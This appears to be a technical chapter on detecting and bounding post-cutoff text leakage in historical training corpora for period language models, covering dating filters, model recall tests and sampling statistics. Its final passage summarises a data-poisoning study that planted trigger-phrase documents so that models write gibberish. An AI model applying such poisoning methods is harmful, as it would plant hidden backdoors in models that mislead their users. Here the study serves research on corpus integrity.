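The 2025 experiments by Underwood and colleagues, described earlier, show that style can reveal a date even when the subject does not. GPT-4o's continuations had the same subjects as the original passages, but a dating model trained on American writing from 1810 to 2009 still gave them modern dates. The model's estimates for genuine passages also varied widely, so the difference was obvious across a large group of passages but much less reliable for any one of them.

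Further training on only about 2,000 period examples made a smaller model's continuations look right. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the dating model relied on coarse features of style. For the tests with human readers, they chose subjects that people understood differently at the time, including Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. The table gives the full results for the experts who had to pick the genuine passage from among three imitations.

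| Source of the passage | Times chosen as genuine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Books of 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini after further training | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

The experts found the genuine passage more than twice as often as the 25% expected from guessing, but they were still wrong in 44% of cases.

By 2026, a model could imitate the style of a decade without special training. In *Chronologic*, the date-estimation program placed GPT-4o's answers an average of 79 years too late, but those of GPT-6 Astra only 4 years too late. Readers can still notice caricature, such as exaggeratedly pious women and "thee" where no one would have used it. Underwood and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell human from machine writing, and it was right 88% of the time. They advise against relying on it much, because further training can make a model's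 text much harder to detect.

A date estimate therefore can't keep good machine-written imitations of old text out of a corpus. This hardly matters for books that a library scanned in 2008, before models could write such imitations. But for old-looking text from recent websites, the builder needs an archived copy or a scan to show that the text isn't new.

### Turning an estimate into a filter

Suppose a program's errors in dating whole books are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 15 years. This assumption is illustrative, but plausible given the results for short passages. The simplest filter for a corpus that ends in 1930 would exclude every book the program dates after 1930. A book written in 1935 would then have a 37% chance of being dated before the cutoff and staying in the corpus. For a book written in 1975, the chance would be about 0.1%.

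A builder can also set a later threshold to avoid deleting so many legitimate books.

| Year of writing | Chance of exclusion with a threshold of 1930 | Chance of exclusion with a threshold of 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 (legitimate) | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 1925 (legitimate) | 37% | 1% |
| 1935 | 63% | 5% |
| 1945 | 84% | 16% |
| 1960 | 98% | 50% |
| 1975 | 99.9% | 84% |

If the legitimate text from the 1920s is spread evenly over the decade, the lower threshold deletes about 37% of it. The higher threshold keeps almost all of it but catches few leaks from the 1930s and 1940s.

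Suppose a corpus has a million books and 1% of them are leaks. The legitimate books are spread evenly over the 80 years before the cutoff, and the leaks over the 50 years after it. The threshold of 1930 catches 88% of the leaks, but only about one in ten excluded books is a leak. With the threshold of 1960, about seven in ten excluded books are leaks, but the filter catches only 41% of the leaks.

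The figure of 0.1% for a book 45 years too late is probably too low, because large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Wang and colleagues' program placed 3% of the Royal Society passages at least three periods away from the right one, an error of more than 40 years. The rate for books should be lower, because these passages were short and the errors went in both directions. A builder still needs to measure the rate on books of known date instead of relying on the formula.

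For most purposes, it is better to compare the estimate with each book's recorded date than with the cutoff. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues ranked each estimate against the estimates for genuine passages of similar length from within 10 years of the target date. This ranking also corrects for any tendency to date a whole period too early or too late.

If errors in the estimated dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, flagging every book that looks at least 35 years later than its recorded date would wrongly flag about 1% of correctly dated books. The rule would catch 84% of books from 1955 recorded as 1905, but only about 5% of books from 1935 recorded as 1925. Even allowing for the old-fashioned style of official records, it should also catch the *Journal of the House of Representatives* in TypewriterLM's corpus, whose date was wrong by at least 179 years.

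Estimates can also reveal a bad batch of records when they can't identify the individual misdated books. Suppose a supplier provides 1,000 books dated 1899, but 100 of them are from 1975. The average estimate would be 7.6 years later than 1899, while the random error in an average of 1,000 correctly dated books would be only about half a year. Genre could also skew the average, as in a collection of legal texts, so the builder should compare the batch with books of similar genres from another library. If the difference remains, someone can check the batch's title pages.

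Dating text by its language and style helps little with text from the first few years after a cutoff. A book from 1933 has a 42% chance of being dated to 1930 or earlier, so a style filter would have been a weak defence against the text from which talkie learned about the New Deal. The builder has to find such books through their title pages and catalogue records. A style estimate also can't catch a single modern name that transcription software has inserted into a page from 1905, because every other word on the page is from 1905.

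## Testing a trained model for knowledge from after the cutoff

Testing a language model trained on a corpus can reveal text from after the cutoff date that every filter missed. If some of the documents describe a later event, the model may be able to describe it too. The tester doesn't need to know which file the information came from or how it was worded. The main drawback is that the builder can run the test only after paying for the training.

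talkie's leaks came to light in this way. In the example that Levine and colleagues published, the question was who was president of the United States in 1936 and which major laws he signed. talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, gave his term as 1933 to 1937, and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It dated the last two to 1935, though both are from 1933. A model limited to 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who had just won re-election as governor of New York by a wide margin. It could hardly have guessed the names of three later laws.

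Levine and colleagues' text attributes this answer to an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, but their caption names the 13-billion-parameter version. Both versions probably had the information, because the larger one dated the New Deal to 1933 in a test by Luo and colleagues. The larger version also has some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie expresses doubt that there will be a second world war. One question can therefore miss a leak, so a tester should ask about each subject several times in different words.

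### Recall of dated events

Luo and colleagues built a larger test, HISTORY-EVENT, from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. It has 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each with a short description and a year. They tested recall in four steps.

1. They removed the 196 events whose description contained a year, which left 2,148.

2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small modern model, answered a question about each remaining event. They kept the 1,744 events for which it gave the right year and showed some knowledge of the event.

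3. They asked each vintage model whether it knew of the event, what it was and when it happened.

4. Gemini graded the answers. The strict criterion required the right year and correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the further information.

A correct answer about an event before the model's cutoff shows ability, and one about a later event suggests leakage.

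| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before instruction training | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after instruction training | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before instruction training | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after 1,030 examples | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
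| TypewriterLM, after 287,860 examples | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, after instruction training | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox (340 million parameters) | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1.2 billion parameters) | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

talkie has the highest relaxed score for later events, but this doesn't mean that its corpus is the least clean. Its 0.9% is about 9 of 1,025 events, while it recalled more than half of the earlier ones. A model that recalls almost nothing can't reveal leakage. Suppose 20 later events had leaked into each corpus and were as well covered there as the earlier events. talkie would recall about 11 of them, but TimeCapsuleLLM would have a 90% chance of recalling none. Its score of zero is almost no evidence that its corpus is clean.

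One way to adjust for ability is to divide the later score by the earlier one. This gives 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for the version of TypewriterLM with more instruction training. TypewriterLM may have more leakage relative to its ability, but the scores are based on about nine and seven answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The result depends heavily on how well the model answers questions. The two versions of talkie share the same corpus, but instruction training raised relaxed recall of earlier events from 8.8% to 53.3%. A builder who tested only the version without instruction training would have found about three suspicious answers instead of nine.

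The strict criterion misses real leaks. On later events, talkie scored zero, although its makers had already found several leaks. Leaked knowledge is often patchy, as in the Roosevelt answer, which had the right laws but two wrong years. The relaxed criterion can report leaks that aren't real, because a model can guess a correct detail or the grader can make a mistake. *TEMPO* (2026) measured such mistakes for a different automated check, using questions whose answers were published after the models' training data ended. The check reported leakage rates of up to 0.7%. At that rate, about seven of talkie's nine answers would be false alarms. With only nine answers, a person can read them all.

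HISTORY-EVENT also covers only events famous enough to appear in a Wikipedia timeline and for a small modern model to have learned about them. A model might learn about copper prices in 1925 from a misdated mining yearbook, and no question in the test would reveal it. The test also can't detect writing from after the cutoff about events before it. If a model learned about Waterloo from a 1950 biography of Napoleon, the test would count its correct answer as ability.

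### Surprise at later events

Luo and colleagues also used all 2,344 events to measure surprise, calculating each model's bits per byte on the description and year of each event. Later events should be harder for a model to predict, and they were for all the vintage models. The table gives the averages for each model's version without instruction training, if they tested one, and for Llama 3.1, a modern model with instruction training.

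| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (cutoff 2023) | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |
| talkie | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TypewriterLM | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

The ratio barely separates talkie from Llama, partly because Llama has a cutoff too. However, only 38 of the events come after Llama's cutoff, which is too few for a reliable average. The ratio also doesn't rank the vintage models by leakage. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, probably because it predicts even the earlier events badly.

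Comparing the models on the same years is more useful. Llama's surprise stayed flat across the decades and even fell slightly for recent ones, while that of the vintage models rose around their cutoffs. This rules out the explanation that descriptions of later events are harder to predict. Liu notes that, since 2021, researchers have recommended comparing such a rise with results from a control model.

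Even with a control, average surprise can detect only widespread leakage. If nine leaked events were as easy for talkie to predict as events from before 1931, its average surprise for later events would fall by only about 0.004 bits per byte. The rise in surprise is also gradual and starts shortly before the cutoff, perhaps because writers had little time to discuss the latest events. Part of the rise may come from the year itself, since "1985" is an unusual number in old text whatever happened that year. A tester could instead look for individual later events with unusually low surprise under the vintage model compared with the control, and then ask the vintage model about them.

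### Testing words instead of events

Kocur measured surprise at single words and short phrases, each at the end of a short Polish sentence such as "On the desk stood a new computer". Fourteen terms were from the period, including the words for telegraph and governess, and 14 were from after 1918, including those for television and smartphone. Kocur compared the largest Wieszcz-XIX model with two modern Polish models.

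| Model | Period terms | Later terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million parameters | 0.886 | 3.947 | +3.061 |
| Bielik, 1.6 billion parameters | 1.390 | 1.263 | −0.127 |
| papuGaPT2, 124 million parameters | 1.502 | 1.222 | −0.280 |

Kocur's model was better than both modern models on the period terms and much worse on the later ones. A generally weak model would have been worse on both. The difference between its gap and Bielik's is 3.188 bits per byte, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.56 to 3.81.

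However, the later terms came from the list that Kocur had used to filter the corpus. A model would assign "Gestapo" a low probability if the filter had removed every document containing the word, even if thousands of other late documents remained. So Kocur ran a second test with 14 later words that the filter had never used, including those for penicillin, radar, nylon and helicopter. These words averaged 3.997 bits per byte, against 3.947 for the filter's own terms. The model's unfamiliarity with later vocabulary is therefore not limited to the words that the filter removed.

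The second test has two weaknesses. Kocur did not run it on the modern models, so it has no control. At least four of the words are in the wrong grammatical case, which makes them harder for any model to predict. For example, the sentence about penicillin has *penicylina* instead of *penicylinę*. The effect of these errors is probably small compared with a gap of about 3 bits per byte.

A more serious limit is that the model passed both tests even though its training text included at least 70 of the 90 later documents that Kocur found in Wolne Lektury. Most were translations of older literature, which would seldom mention radar or smartphones. The word tests are good evidence that the corpus contains little ordinary modern writing, but they can't rule out later text on old subjects.

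Kocur also gave the model eight sentences to complete, each needing a fact from after 1918. In its completions, the fall of the Berlin Wall was a building collapse in 1896 that killed a crown prince, and Poland joined the European Union in 1669. These mistakes are reassuring, because a model with leaked information would probably have come closer.

### ChronoGPT's presidents and major events

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* reports two tests of 26 ChronoGPT models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. In one, each model completed a list of American presidents by naming the winner of a given election. In the other, it completed sentences about major events, such as "The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was introduced in response to the 2001 Enron", where the right answer was "scandal".

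| Test | Different questions | Correct before the cutoff | Correct after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents | 6 | 67 of 83 | 0 of 73 |
| Major events | 6 | 76 of 80 | 0 of 76 |

The paper concludes that the training text shows no evidence of leakage. Zero correct answers out of 149 is weaker support than it looks, because the answers come from only 11 questions about later facts, asked repeatedly. (The 1992 election came before every model's cutoff.) The models also aren't independent, because each year's model continues the training of the previous one.

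If the 149 answers were independent, the result would rule out a recall rate for later facts above about 2%, with 95% confidence. For 11 independent questions, the limit is about 24%. Individual models gave even fewer answers about later facts, and the 2023 model gave only one.

The presidents test can also miss information that a model was trained on. Every model from 2015 to 2024 gave "George W." as the winner of the 2008 election, although its training text covered years of Barack Obama's presidency. A few leaked mentions of a future president could easily have gone undetected, especially because the scoring uses only the model's most probable answer. A more sensitive test would check whether the right name had become more probable than in earlier models.

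The tests do suggest that the training data did not include a large quantity of later text. Presidents and worldwide crises appear in so much writing that such a quantity would probably have produced at least one correct answer. But a back-test may depend on much less famous facts, such as one company's profits, and testing 11 famous facts reveals little about whether the model knows them.

### Telling leakage from a good guess

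A correct answer can also be a guess. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024 and asked whether the American economy had grown faster or slower than 2% a year in that quarter. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random quarter of fast growth above a random quarter of slow growth, so guessing would give 0.5.

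A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes couldn't have been in its training data. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the full set. The fairest comparison was with a series of ChronoGPT models, each used only for quarters whose growth figures came out after its training ended. This series scored 0.48. Six of the seven modern models scored clearly higher, so they had probably memorized some outcomes.

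Another of their tests asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. It failed because DatedGPT models scored 0.79 on 31 changes they couldn't have known about. Without a control group of models that lacked this knowledge, a tester would have mistaken that score for leakage.

In the same study, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models did not do measurably better on economic outcomes that their training text could have covered than on later ones. If a test can't detect information that was allowed in the training text, its failure to find leaked information is weak evidence that none leaked.

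Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is not enough either. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after their training ended. Four still did better on the older questions because a model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date, yet this pattern is usually taken as a sign of leakage. The paper proves that telling the two causes apart requires outside information, such as results from a clean control model, no matter how many scores are collected.

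Suppose the tested model's average error rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, while a suitable control's error on the same questions rises from 0.18 to 0.21. Later questions therefore add 0.03 to the error even without leakage, and the remaining 0.02 of the tested model's increase is the estimated effect of leakage. This estimate is valid only if the passing of time affects both models equally, and a control that is too weak will make the leakage look larger than it is.

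Partial knowledge can matter more than a recall test suggests. The paper models a leaked forecast as a weighted average of the forecast made without leakage and the true outcome, with weight w on the outcome. Leakage then reduces the squared error by a share w(2 − w). A model whose forecast moves halfway towards the outcome therefore gets 75% of the error reduction it would get from knowing the answer, even if it couldn't state the outcome when asked.

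Testers also need to word questions carefully. A model asked about the event "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA" can give a plausible answer by rephrasing the question, so both HISTORY-EVENT criteria require more than that. Other questions have a valid answer from an earlier period. When Kocur's model completed a sentence about the heaviest fighting in the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, it gave 1830–31, the date of an earlier uprising. Testers can estimate how often guessing succeeds by including invented events.

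Proper names give the clearest evidence. In the earnings-call example from Yan and colleagues, "COVID-19" could only have come from later text. "Pandemic" and "supply chain" also appeared more often in the model's risk predictions for 2020 than in those for 2019. This also suggests leakage, but any single use of those words could be a sensible guess.

Searching a model's written reasoning for facts from after the cutoff can also find leaks, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that finding none does not rule them out. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead used ChronoGPT's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, to predict when 76 people with biographies on Wikipedia in 2007 would die. The average error was 1.72 with the 2007 model and 1.59 with the 2014 model, whose training data could have covered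 many of the deaths. Because the improvement was so small, the method would probably miss light leakage.

Planting leaks is the best way to find out what a test can detect. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* did this with pairs of otherwise identical models, and its methods found the planted information and reported nothing for the clean model. A corpus builder could do the same with two small models, adding 50 known documents from after the cutoff to the training data of one, and check whether the models can be told apart by their answers to the test questions.

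### Later knowledge from instruction training

A leaked answer can also come from instruction training, in which case searching the main corpus won't find its source. The simplest check is to ask the model the same question before and after this training. If the earlier version gives the answer, the corpus is the likely source. If only the later version does, the training may have added the fact or just made the model better at expressing it, so the tester has to search both the corpus and the instruction examples.

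ChronoGPT's developers used GPT-4.1 to check each training example for anything that was unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept about 425,000 examples that it passed with the highest confidence, and used the same ones for every cutoff. The models with the zero scores above had already been trained on these examples, so this training did not add any of the later facts tested. But many of the examples came from modern models, and removing later facts does not remove those models' style.

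TypewriterLM's stricter rule limits each answer to the words of one source passage and a short list of function words. A program enforces this, with small allowances for word endings, hyphens and scanning errors, and also requires any number in the answer to occur in the passage. For example, if a passage reads "The engine drew six carriages to Bristol", the answer "Six carriages were drawn to Bristol" could pass, but "The locomotive pulled six carriages" could not, because "locomotive" and "pulled" are not in the passage.

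The rule keeps out new words, but a modern model could still combine old words into an idea from after the cutoff. The rule also depends on correct dates, so a passage from a misdated volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* would pass along with its later facts.

The questions are less strictly controlled than the answers. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for knowledge from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for the larger set of 287,860, but a modern model chose which question-answer pairs to keep.

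talkie had more contact with modern models. Besides grading its answers, Claude took part in conversations with talkie that became training examples. Grading alone can make a leak more visible. If talkie names Roosevelt in one answer out of ten and the grader prefers that answer because it is correct, training will make it more common.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Once a leak appears to come from the corpus, the builder can look for the document that caused it. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers to likely sources. The general method has four steps.

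1. Choose the most distinctive names, dates or phrases in the answer, such as "Fair Housing Act".

2. Search the training text for them, allowing for older spellings and scanning errors.

3. Read the matches and check that they are late and contain the leaked fact. An early document may use the same words in another sense.

4. Find out how the document got past the date filter, and look for others that did so in the same way.

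The last step is the most valuable. One late volume matters little by itself, but Luo and colleagues found the problem with serials' dates through it, and that problem could affect many more volumes.

Ordinary search is slow on a corpus of billions of words. The search tool infini-gram, made for training text, uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which would take about 38 steps for talkie's 260 billion tokens.

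Arunkumar and colleagues used infini-gram to search the main training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for Federal Reserve documents. For each document, they searched for up to three 14-word sequences that appeared in no earlier document. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

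Membership scores are a common shortcut that needs no access to the corpus. They estimate whether a model was trained on a document from how well it predicts the document's least likely words. When tested, these scores mostly reflected the document's period and type, and among documents of the same type and year, they barely separated those in the corpus from the rest. They are therefore a poor way to identify late documents, because late and early text differ in style even if the model was trained on neither.

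Exact search works less well on scanned books. If errors were independent, then at the 4.7% word error rate that Kocur measured, only about half of all 14-word sequences would be free of errors, compared with about 87% of three-word sequences. Short, distinctive phrases are therefore better search terms. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that passage, since the training data may contain the same information elsewhere in other words.

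OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, automates the search for OLMo models by showing training documents that share long stretches of wording with a model's answer. A builder could index a historical corpus in the same way, but this would miss the sources of paraphrased answers. Influence functions can find those sources by estimating how much less likely an answer would be if a particular document had been left out of training. They need far more computing than a text search, so it makes sense to use them only on documents that a search or a date check has already flagged.

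The most direct way to confirm that the suspected documents caused the leak is to remove them, retrain the model and repeat the question. A changed answer is only weak evidence if the model rarely gave the leaked one, so the builder should ask the question many times before and after the removal. A small model may be enough for this test if it also reproduced the leak before the documents were removed.

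## How clean a corpus can be certified to be

No filter or model test can show that a large corpus is completely free of later text. A builder can still make three useful claims about what remains, but they are easy to confuse, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero claim | Nothing in the corpus is from after the cutoff date | A reliable date for every page of every document, and for anything that scanning or cleaning added |
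| Bounded claim | Later text makes up no more than a stated share | A random sample, and a measured error rate for the people who read it |
| Fitness claim | The remaining later text would not change the result of a particular use | A full search for late text on the relevant subject, and a model test that can detect small leaks |

A claim that a corpus contains no anachronistic text is false if even one modern footnote remains. The surest way to make the claim true is to use no historical writing. Arunkumar and colleagues mention MACROCAST, a forecasting model trained on artificial series of numbers, but no model could learn how people wrote in 1913 from such data.

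A claim that a corpus is fit for a particular use can hold even if the corpus contains plenty of text from after the cutoff date on unrelated subjects, but a single late article on a relevant subject could make it false. Engelberg and colleagues say that whether lookahead bias matters for a given use is an empirical question, and note that answering it requires test data free of the same bias.

### What a clean random sample proves

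Suppose someone reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds none from after the cutoff. If a share p of the corpus were from after the cutoff, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.1% and smaller for higher p. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the corpus postdates the cutoff.

If a sample of n documents contains no late ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of late documents in the corpus is roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% would still allow 294 late documents among the 294,369 in Wieszcz-XIX.

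| Bound, with 95% confidence | Clean documents needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | 100,000 hours |

Certifying a bound of one late document in a million would require checking ten times as many documents as Wieszcz-XIX contains. In a corpus the size of Wieszcz-XIX, that bound would mean no late documents, which sampling can't establish efficiently. If exactly one document were late, a reader would have to check 279,651 documents, or 95% of the corpus, for a 95% chance of finding it.

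Much smaller samples are common. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tested whether five language models already knew research papers published after its cutoff by asking each about 10 randomly chosen papers, and found no reliable recall. With a sample of 10, a model that knew about a quarter of all such papers would still have a 5% chance of passing. The paper acknowledges that some contamination may remain.

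A sample with a few late documents is still informative. One late document in 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. The bound is only meaningful if the builder reports every sample, rather than deleting the late documents and drawing again until a sample is clean. If the true rate stays at 0.1%, each new sample has a 5% chance of being clean, so a builder who tries 14 times will probably get a clean one.

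The bound is also on the share of documents that are late, not the share of text. In Wieszcz-XIX the median document is 53 kB long and the mean is 77 kB, because a few are very long. If 0.1% of the documents were late and they were twice the average length, they would hold 0.2% of the text. To bound the share of text, the builder can pick random points in the corpus and have someone read the passage around each one. This also samples late introductions in proportion to their length, which reading only the first page of each document would not. But a passage is harder to date than a whole book, so readers will make more mistakes.

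### Readers who miss late text

If readers recognise only a share s of the late documents they read, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). When s is 80%, a clean sample of 3,000 documents gives a bound of 0.125%, or 368 documents in Wieszcz-XIX. When s is 50%, the bound is 0.2%, or 589 documents.

To measure s, the builder can mix known late documents into the readers' pile without telling them. If the readers spot 40 out of 50, the best estimate is 80%, but anything from 66% to 90% is plausible, and a cautious builder would use 66%. The planted documents have to be as hard to spot as the late documents already in the corpus, because readers who catch every 1990s computer manual may still miss a 1950 essay on Shakespeare.

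Using a language model instead of human readers makes it possible to check everything. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller et al., 2026) estimates that having a Gemini model judge all 6.95 billion items in a web collection would cost about $46 million, or two-thirds of a cent per item. At that price, checking Wieszcz-XIX in passages of 2,000 bytes would cost about $75,000. A national library could afford that, but Kocur spent only about $104 on training all three models. A judge that catches 95% of the late passages would still leave 5% in place, so the result would support an upper limit on how much late text remains, but not a claim that none does.

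### Sampling where leaks are likely

Randomly sampling a whole corpus is an inefficient way to find leaks. A random sample of 3,000 documents from Wieszcz-XIX would include about 28 from Wolne Lektury, the library with the late translations. The sample would have a 40% chance of containing none of the 90 documents that Kocur has since identified as certainly late. A random sample of 300 documents from Wolne Lektury alone would include about ten of those 90.

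The leak rate among suspicious documents doesn't apply to the rest of the corpus. Ten leaks in 300 is 3.3%, which is right for Wolne Lektury but far too high for the whole corpus. Sampling each part separately and weighting the results by size corrects for this.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 suspicious documents and 290,000 ordinary ones. A reader checks 1,000 of the suspicious documents and finds 50 late, which suggests about 500 in that group. The reader also checks 2,000 ordinary documents and finds none late. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% for that group, so it could contain up to 435 late documents. Checking only the suspicious documents would have given no bound for the ordinary ones.

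### Correcting a detector's count

A program can check every document, but its count includes false alarms and omits the leaks it missed. If p is the true share of late documents, s the program's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags 2.88% of a corpus, the corrected estimate of the leak rate is (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%. When leaks are rare, though, this estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

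| False-alarm rate | Estimated share of late documents |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.56% |
| 2.0% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.43% |
| 3.0% | Below zero |

Few builders know their filter's false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. It is safer to read the flagged documents, or a random sample of them, and correct only for the filter's sensitivity. If 9,000 flagged documents turn out to have been written after the cutoff date and the filter catches 90% of such documents, the corpus contained about 10,000 of them before filtering.

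A filter's miss rate, the share of unwanted passages it keeps, is also easy to mistake for the share of unwanted text in the finished corpus. Li and colleagues faced a problem much like date filtering, since they wanted a corpus with nothing above American elementary school level. They tested their filter on 6,000 passages above that level from an outside collection, and it kept 2.48% of them. Most of the kept passages were web debris or simple stories, and only three of the 6,000 (0.05%) had clearly advanced content. They describe 2.48% as a conservative upper bound on leakage.

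The 2.48% miss rate is the share of advanced passages that the filter let through. The share of the finished corpus that is advanced also depends on how common such passages were in the source. Suppose 95% of the original web pages were too advanced, and the filter keeps 35% of the suitable ones, as it did in one test. Advanced pages would then make up 57% of the finished corpus at a miss rate of 2.48%, and 2.6% at a miss rate of 0.05%. If the source were library books of which only 1% are late, even the higher miss rate would leave 0.07%. A builder therefore needs to estimate the original rate before using a filter's test score to support a claim about the corpus.

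### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Capture-recapture can estimate how many leaks two detectors have both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose a word filter finds 400 confirmed leaks and a title-page check finds 300, with 240 found by both. The word filter caught 240 of the title-page check's 300 leaks, so its sensitivity is about 80%. If its 400 leaks are about 80% of the total, the total is about 500. Together the two checks found 460 different documents, which leaves about 40 undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

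The calculation assumes that leaks missed by one detector are no harder than other leaks for the second to find, which is often untrue. Suppose a corpus has 500 easy leaks, of which each detector finds 90%, and 500 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. The hard ones might be modern books with no modern words and no readable title page.

| | Easy leaks | Hard leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
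| Found by each detector | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Found by both | 405 | 5 | 410 |

The formula gives 500 × 500 ÷ 410, or about 610 leaks. Since the detectors found 590 between them, the builder would conclude that only 20 remain, when 410 actually do. If neither detector could find any of the hard leaks, those leaks would not affect the estimate.

Someone could try this with Kocur's published exclusion lists, but they have the same problem. The rule for noisy modern words and the rule for late years both require modern spelling, so a late document that reproduces the old spelling will usually escape both. Their overlap would therefore make the audit look more complete than it was. A word filter and a check of title pages are a better pair because they depend on different evidence. When two detectors tend to find different kinds of leak, the overlap is small and the estimate of total leaks is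 too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

### Audits that repeat the filter

Before filtering, 331 documents in Kocur's collection contained the word *hitler* and 641 contained "copyright". The filter removed every document with either word, so both counts fell to zero. These zeros confirm only that the filter ran, because a document from after the cutoff date that contained neither word would have stayed without changing the counts.

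Testing the model with the filter's own words has a similar weakness. Kocur counted the audit's markers in 64 passages written by the largest model and found none. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about 5% of passages.

One remedy is to split the list of markers at random before filtering, using half to filter and half to audit. If the audit words turn up in 50 of the remaining documents, the filter missed some. Kocur held back 14 later words to test the model, and a builder can also count such words in the corpus before training. Li and colleagues searched their filtered corpus for 126 phrases from school standards for older children, such as "kinetic energy", excluding any that shared a word with their filter's blocklist. The phrases appeared in 0.09% of the remaining passages.

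Modern words held back from the filter for an audit can be used only once. If the builder deletes the documents they find, those words have become part of the filter, and the builder needs new ones for the next audit. Held-back words also can't find texts written after the cutoff date that contain no modern words, however many are used.

The builder can test the filter by planting perhaps 300 known late documents with false early dates before filtering, including essays, sermons and translations in plain language, and counting how many survive. If 60 do, the filter's sensitivity on such documents is about 80%. The builder needs to keep a list of the planted files and remove them afterwards, or the test will leave late text in the corpus.

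Outside auditors are useful because they can choose their tests after the builder has frozen the filter. Kocur notes that auditors of published training corpora keep finding things that the builders did not report. Li and colleagues' filter let through none of the advanced passages in a collection they had used while building it, but 2.48% of those in an outside collection, which suggests why independent material matters. Most of the difference was debris, which they could learn only by reading what got through.

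A well-designed audit can also wrongly clear a model. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined forecasts of whether cancer trials would run to completion. The usual check tests whether the models still do well on trials with recently posted results, and compares them with a program that can't memorise anything. By this check, the models did not seem to rely on memory. But when given only registry numbers, every model could name most of the trials, including the most recent ones. The check had no unseen group to compare with, because nearly all the trials had finished before the models' training ended.

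### How few documents can teach a model something

A small percentage of a large corpus is a lot of text. In talkie's corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.04% is 104 million tokens, or about a thousand books of 100,000 tokens each. Whether that matters depends on how much text a model needs to learn something.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. Each poisoned document was the start of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained 72 models in all.

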